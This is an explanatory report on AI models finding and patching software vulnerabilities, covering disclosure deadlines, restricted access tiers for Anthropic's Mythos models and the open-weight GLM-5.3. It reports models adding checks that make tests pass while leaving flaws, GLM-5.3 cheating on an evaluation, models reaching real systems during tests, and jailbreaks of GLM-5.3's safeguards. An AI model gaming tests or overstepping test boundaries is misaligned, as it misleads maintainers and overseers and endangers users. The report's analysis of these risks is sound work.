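In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog of some 23,000 candidates at its pace so far. That is too pessimistic, because it assumes that every candidate needs to be reported. There is more support for Garrity's other concern, that other people with similar tools will find many of the same flaws during such a delay. Some patches on Anthropic's ledger already appeared to predate Anthropic's reports, which may mean that somebody else found those flaws first.

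### Can models write the patches?

If people can't fix flaws quickly enough, models might be able to write the fixes too. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this with ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a 2026 study by the password-manager company 1Password. They chose six serious flaws that software makers had disclosed between March and May, including a Chrome sandbox escape and a Linux kernel flaw known as Copy Fail. The models were unlikely to have seen flaws this recent in training, and the researchers barred them from looking at the official fixes.

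In some runs a model had one attempt at a patch, in others it could use a checking tool and try again, and in others it could explore freely. The researchers also varied the instructions, some of which contained incomplete or wrong information. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and introduced no errors in the program's behavior.

Both models had a low success rate. They often blocked some routes to a flaw and missed others, or added a check that made the tests pass but left the underlying mistake in place. Sometimes they repaired the flaw but subtly changed what the program did. A partial repair can be worse than an obvious failure, because the maintainer may close the report and stop looking.

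The study probably makes AI patching look worse than it is in routine use. The researchers picked flaws with complicated fixes, and a maintainer would try to give the model correct information. The two models also graded the patches, although the researchers had each one check the other's work and sent disagreements to people. But the hard cases matter most for flaws like those in October, where a faulty fix could leave a browser or server open to attack. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that models can still help if engineers who know the code supervise them closely. That saves the engineers some time, but their availability still limits how many serious flaws a project can fix.

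### When a finished fix has far to travel

A correct patch still has to reach the affected machines, which can take a long time. The 18-year-old firmware flaw that Anthropic described in November, for example, was in EDK II, a project whose code many manufacturers build into their own products.

A fix to EDK II therefore has to pass through several companies. Firmware suppliers add it to their versions, server makers test it on each model they still support, and administrators install the update, usually restarting the server. Manufacturers may no longer issue updates for older servers. The fix may take months to reach machines, compared with days or weeks for a Chrome fix.

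The delay is dangerous because attackers can study a fix to work out what was wrong. Once a fix is released, the flaw is called an N-day. Anthropic attributes a large part of the real-world harm from hacking to N-days. In June 2026, its *Measuring LLMs' Impact on N-day Exploits* examined how far language models can speed up and automate writing exploits for them.

In April, Mythos Preview had already built one such exploit for Linux in less than a day. A hospital that installs updates two weeks after their release is protected if attackers need three weeks to build an exploit, but exposed for 13 days if they need one day.

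### Shorter deadlines

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, now treats the time between a patch and its exploitation as effectively zero. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls this a "reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". Since 2021 the team had given makers 90 days to fix a flaw and another 30 for users to install the patch. Silvanovich argues that the extra 30 days no longer protect users and can give them a "false sense of secrecy".

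*Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Project Zero will reduce its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic will shorten its deadlines sooner, starting with flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Software makers will have 30 days for high or critical flaws and 45 days for others, and Anthropic will publish full details 30 days after a patch instead of 45.

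Anthropic's two reasons are that models can now help write fixes and that other people are increasingly likely to find the same flaw. The second reason is stronger, because secrecy protects users only while nobody else knows about the flaw. A long deadline loses much of its value if someone finds the flaw with a rival model in the second week. The 1Password results are evidence against the first reason, at least for complicated repairs.

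If Silvanovich is right about attackers, Anthropic's post put Chrome users in little additional danger, because capable attackers could already have started from the patch. A clear explanation might still save less skilled attackers a lot of work, which is a reason to wait before publishing full details, as Anthropic has done.

Shorter deadlines do not give projects more people to fix bugs. Anthropic promises to include a suggested patch where possible and to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. It will also negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. Its record suggests that it will extend deadlines. In November it still held serious reports whose 90 days had run out, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious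 bugs* that these flaws had already remained unfixed past a deadline three times as long as the new one.

### OSS Scanner

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects, on 8 October. A project that joins gets an initial scan and then periodic ones, and the findings go to its maintainers without human review. Findings therefore don't wait in a queue at Anthropic, but the maintainers must check them themselves.

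The amount of work involved depends on the quality of the reports, and early results were good. Pogorelec (2026) says in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that professional testers checked 97 findings rated high or critical in 48 projects. They found that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that a report with a working exploit is especially useful because an engineer can verify it right away. Anthropic warns that reports may still overstate how serious a flaw is.

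According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is for established, important projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. More reports won't help a volunteer who already has a backlog of unread ones. Projects can pause the reports, and unreviewed findings have no mandatory deadline. This spares maintainers some pressure but also means a real flaw could stay unfixed for a long time.

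### Preventing flaws and removing code

Projects could also have a model scan every change to their code before release. A flaw caught at that point needs no CVE number, emergency update or disclosure deadline, and the programmer who made the mistake still remembers the code. These scans would not catch old mistakes, such as the 18-year-old firmware flaw. A scan that reads only the changed lines could also miss flaws in how new code interacts with old code elsewhere. And if the scanner raises many false alarms, programmers will start to ignore it.

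Removing features that few people need also protects against old flaws, including those nobody has found. An attacker can't use the Windows flaw, CVE-2026-33096, against a server that doesn't run HTTP/3, even if the server's administrator has never heard of the flaw. Deleting the code also means maintainers no longer have to check and repair it. But it is hard to know which features people need. One that looks abandoned may be essential to one factory or hospital, and many administrators don't know which features their software has turned on. For example, some Go programs request multipath TCP by default.

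Turning a feature off by default is less disruptive than removing it, because people who need it can turn it back on. But the flawed code remains, and anyone who turns the feature back on still needs a patch.

TNW (2026) reports that in August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. The credits can fund patches for widely used projects, automated scanning and repair, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Such designs could reduce the backlog most in the long run, since one can make hundreds of patches unnecessary, but rewriting established software usually takes years. Credits also do little for a project that mainly lacks people with time to review patches.

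## Who can use such models, and whether attackers or defenders gain

The research model that built the five exploits is internal to Anthropic, so customers can't use it. As of late October, Anthropic had given no date for a possible release, according to InternetUA. The company launched Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, but the timing alone does not show that the two models are related.

Security professionals can, however, get other Claude models with fewer restrictions than the public faces.

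### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners for the restricted release of Mythos Preview in April, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June, Anthropic said a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. Such safeguards are hard to build because an engineer checking whether a flaw is serious may make the same request as an attacker.

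Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program, which let approved professionals use its public models with fewer interruptions. On 6 October 2026, three weeks before it announced the exploits, it expanded this programme to three tiers and said that Glasswing's members would move into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
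|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking reported flaws | Building exploits and making authorised attacks to test an organisation's defences | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

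All three tiers include Mythos models, but they differ in how far Anthropic relaxes its classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. An independent researcher with a paid plan and a passport can now apply to use a Mythos model for defensive work, six months after Anthropic limited the first one to about 50 organisations. Even Specialized Access excludes denial-of-service attacks, so no tier permits a customer to crash other people's servers, which the Windows exploit could do.

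Anthropic reviews every application for the top tier together with the US government. It also keeps participants' data to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. In an earlier October version of the rules, Anthropic said it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. A competent and honest security firm could therefore fail to qualify because of its country or customers.

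### Why Anthropic wants defenders to go first

Anthropic expects powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Carlini and colleagues compare these models with fuzzing tools, which helped attackers find flaws at first but later became central to defence.

There are good reasons to expect the same of AI models. A software maker has the source code, can scan a program before release and can fix a flaw for everyone at once. An attacker who finds the same flaw can use it only until the fix arrives. If models become good enough to find nearly every serious flaw in new code, an attacker with a similar model will find little that the maker has missed.

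The transition is more dangerous, because the software in use today contains decades of mistakes that nobody has searched for in this way. An attacker may need only a few of them, while defenders have to deal with them all. Anthropic therefore argues that defenders should get access first and fix as many of these flaws as they can before attackers have similar models.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Glasswing's members used their early access to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. That figure does not show how many were fixed.

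### Slow fixes

In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP warned that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Anthropic's figures for open-source software support the warning, since by November maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws it had reported.

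Claude Security, a product based on Anthropic's publicly available Opus 4.8 model, has had better results. According to CyberScoop, users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with it in three weeks. A company that repairs its own code does not have to wait for a volunteer to read a report, which may explain much of the difference. The number of patches does not show how serious the flaws were or whether every repair was complete.

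Whether attackers or defenders gain probably depends on the software. Chrome has full-time engineers and updates itself, so its users benefit when a model finds flaws early. If a model finds a flaw in an old server whose manufacturer no longer issues updates, the flaw stays unpatched and more people learn how to exploit it.

### Commercial interests and small teams

Anthropic sells the models it wants defenders to use. Once Glasswing's free credits run out, members pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they send to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produces. The Cyber Verification Program requires a paid plan. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) charges more broadly that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively.

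Anthropic's argument suits its business, but part of it has support from government agencies with no models to sell. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reports that the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have warned that AI is accelerating cyber threats. Their warning supports Anthropic's view of the danger, but not its claim to decide who gets access. Anthropic itself suggested in April that, in the medium term, an independent body might be the best place to continue large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Creating such a body would answer Thompson's charge better than any assurance from the company.

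Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, objects that restricted access leaves out smaller defenders. Baptista and Chen report its view that advanced tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few companies with closed models. Z.ai competes with those companies, so this argument also suits its business. The objection was also fair for Glasswing at launch, when most of its partners were very large companies.

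Anthropic has since addressed part of the objection by letting open-source maintainers and other individuals apply for Defense Access. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August the company also made Mythos 5's security abilities available through partner companies and offered open-source developers $35 million in credits.

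Small teams still have a harder time getting permission to build exploits. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent CVE credit. A smaller firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. A researcher who works alone cannot qualify.

### GLM-5.3 and the end of the head start

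Restricting access works only until somebody releases a comparable model without the restrictions. Z.ai came close in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run on their own computers and alter.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the download of its new model for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register before using their most capable models for exploits. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning about open-weight models with such strong security skills. According to Baptista and Chen, critics say safeguards are harder to enforce once other people can change the model.

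In September, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk (2026) estimates in *Open weights, no brakes* that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether costs about $1,200.

Vonk also gives the figures from Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview:

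| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Build a complete exploit for a known flaw in V8 | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Take control of an open-source program | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% of 100 tasks |

Differences this small could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on the second test.

In a less formal trial, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researcher used a locally built copy of the browser, which may have lacked some of the protections in the version people download.

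Anthropic ran these tests in isolation, against targets created only for testing. This precaution matters because AI models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026.

By this comparison, the defenders' head start lasted less than five months, from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, to around the end of August, when GLM-5.3 became available to download.

### Is the lag six months?

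Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a somewhat longer estimate. In October, the research group found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cybersecurity ability, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied two older open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the frontier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and models, so Epoch AI's figure does not mean the gap has widened again.

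Some researchers doubt that a single figure is useful. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argued in April that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be inferior, and gave the security skills of GLM 5.1 as an example. A test by the security company Semgrep, *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026), found that GLM-5.3 was about as good as Opus 4.8 at detecting flaws and much cheaper to use. An attacker with a fixed budget might prefer the cheaper model even if it were slightly worse, because it allows more attempts.

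The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multi-stage attacks, but in a separate evaluation the model broke its instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A test that checks only the final answer would overstate the ability of a model that cheats.

If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model could match the October research model by about May 2027. This could happen sooner, because the research model had been finding flaws for months before Anthropic announced the results.

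If closed models keep improving, restricting each new one can give defenders another few months, so Risky Business went too far in June when it argued that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. In July, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, still judged the open-weight model GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. By September, it considered GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. A few extra months help a browser maker, which can ship several updates in that time, much more than a company that patches its servers once a year.

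Anthropic believes that part of GLM-5.3's ability came from distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, of distilling the security skills of leading US models. Anthropic objects to companies doing this without permission. Z.ai explains the ability differently, writing in a statement that Semgrep quotes that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company expanded the later stages of training.

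Both explanations could be partly true. If distillation played a large role, restricting access to a model also slows the spread of its abilities, because competitors without access cannot train on its answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%.

### Evidence of real misuse

Distillation is a form of misuse that Anthropic described in its September 2026 threat report. Companies that do it often use networks of fraudulent accounts, and Anthropic says the method has done much to help overseas laboratories keep pace with American ones.

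The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3 became available to download, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (reported in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models.

It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence that attackers are not using GLM-5.3. Someone who runs the model on their own computer leaves no record with Z.ai, a finished exploit rarely shows which model helped write it, and victims may take months to notice a theft. Anthropic can more easily detect misuse of Claude because it can examine its customers' activity.

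Three weeks after Lambert's article, Epoch AI published a test of GLM-5.3. Its researchers gave the model security fixes for Firefox that were already public but that Mozilla had not yet shipped in an update, so even careful users could not have installed them. The model turned the fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.
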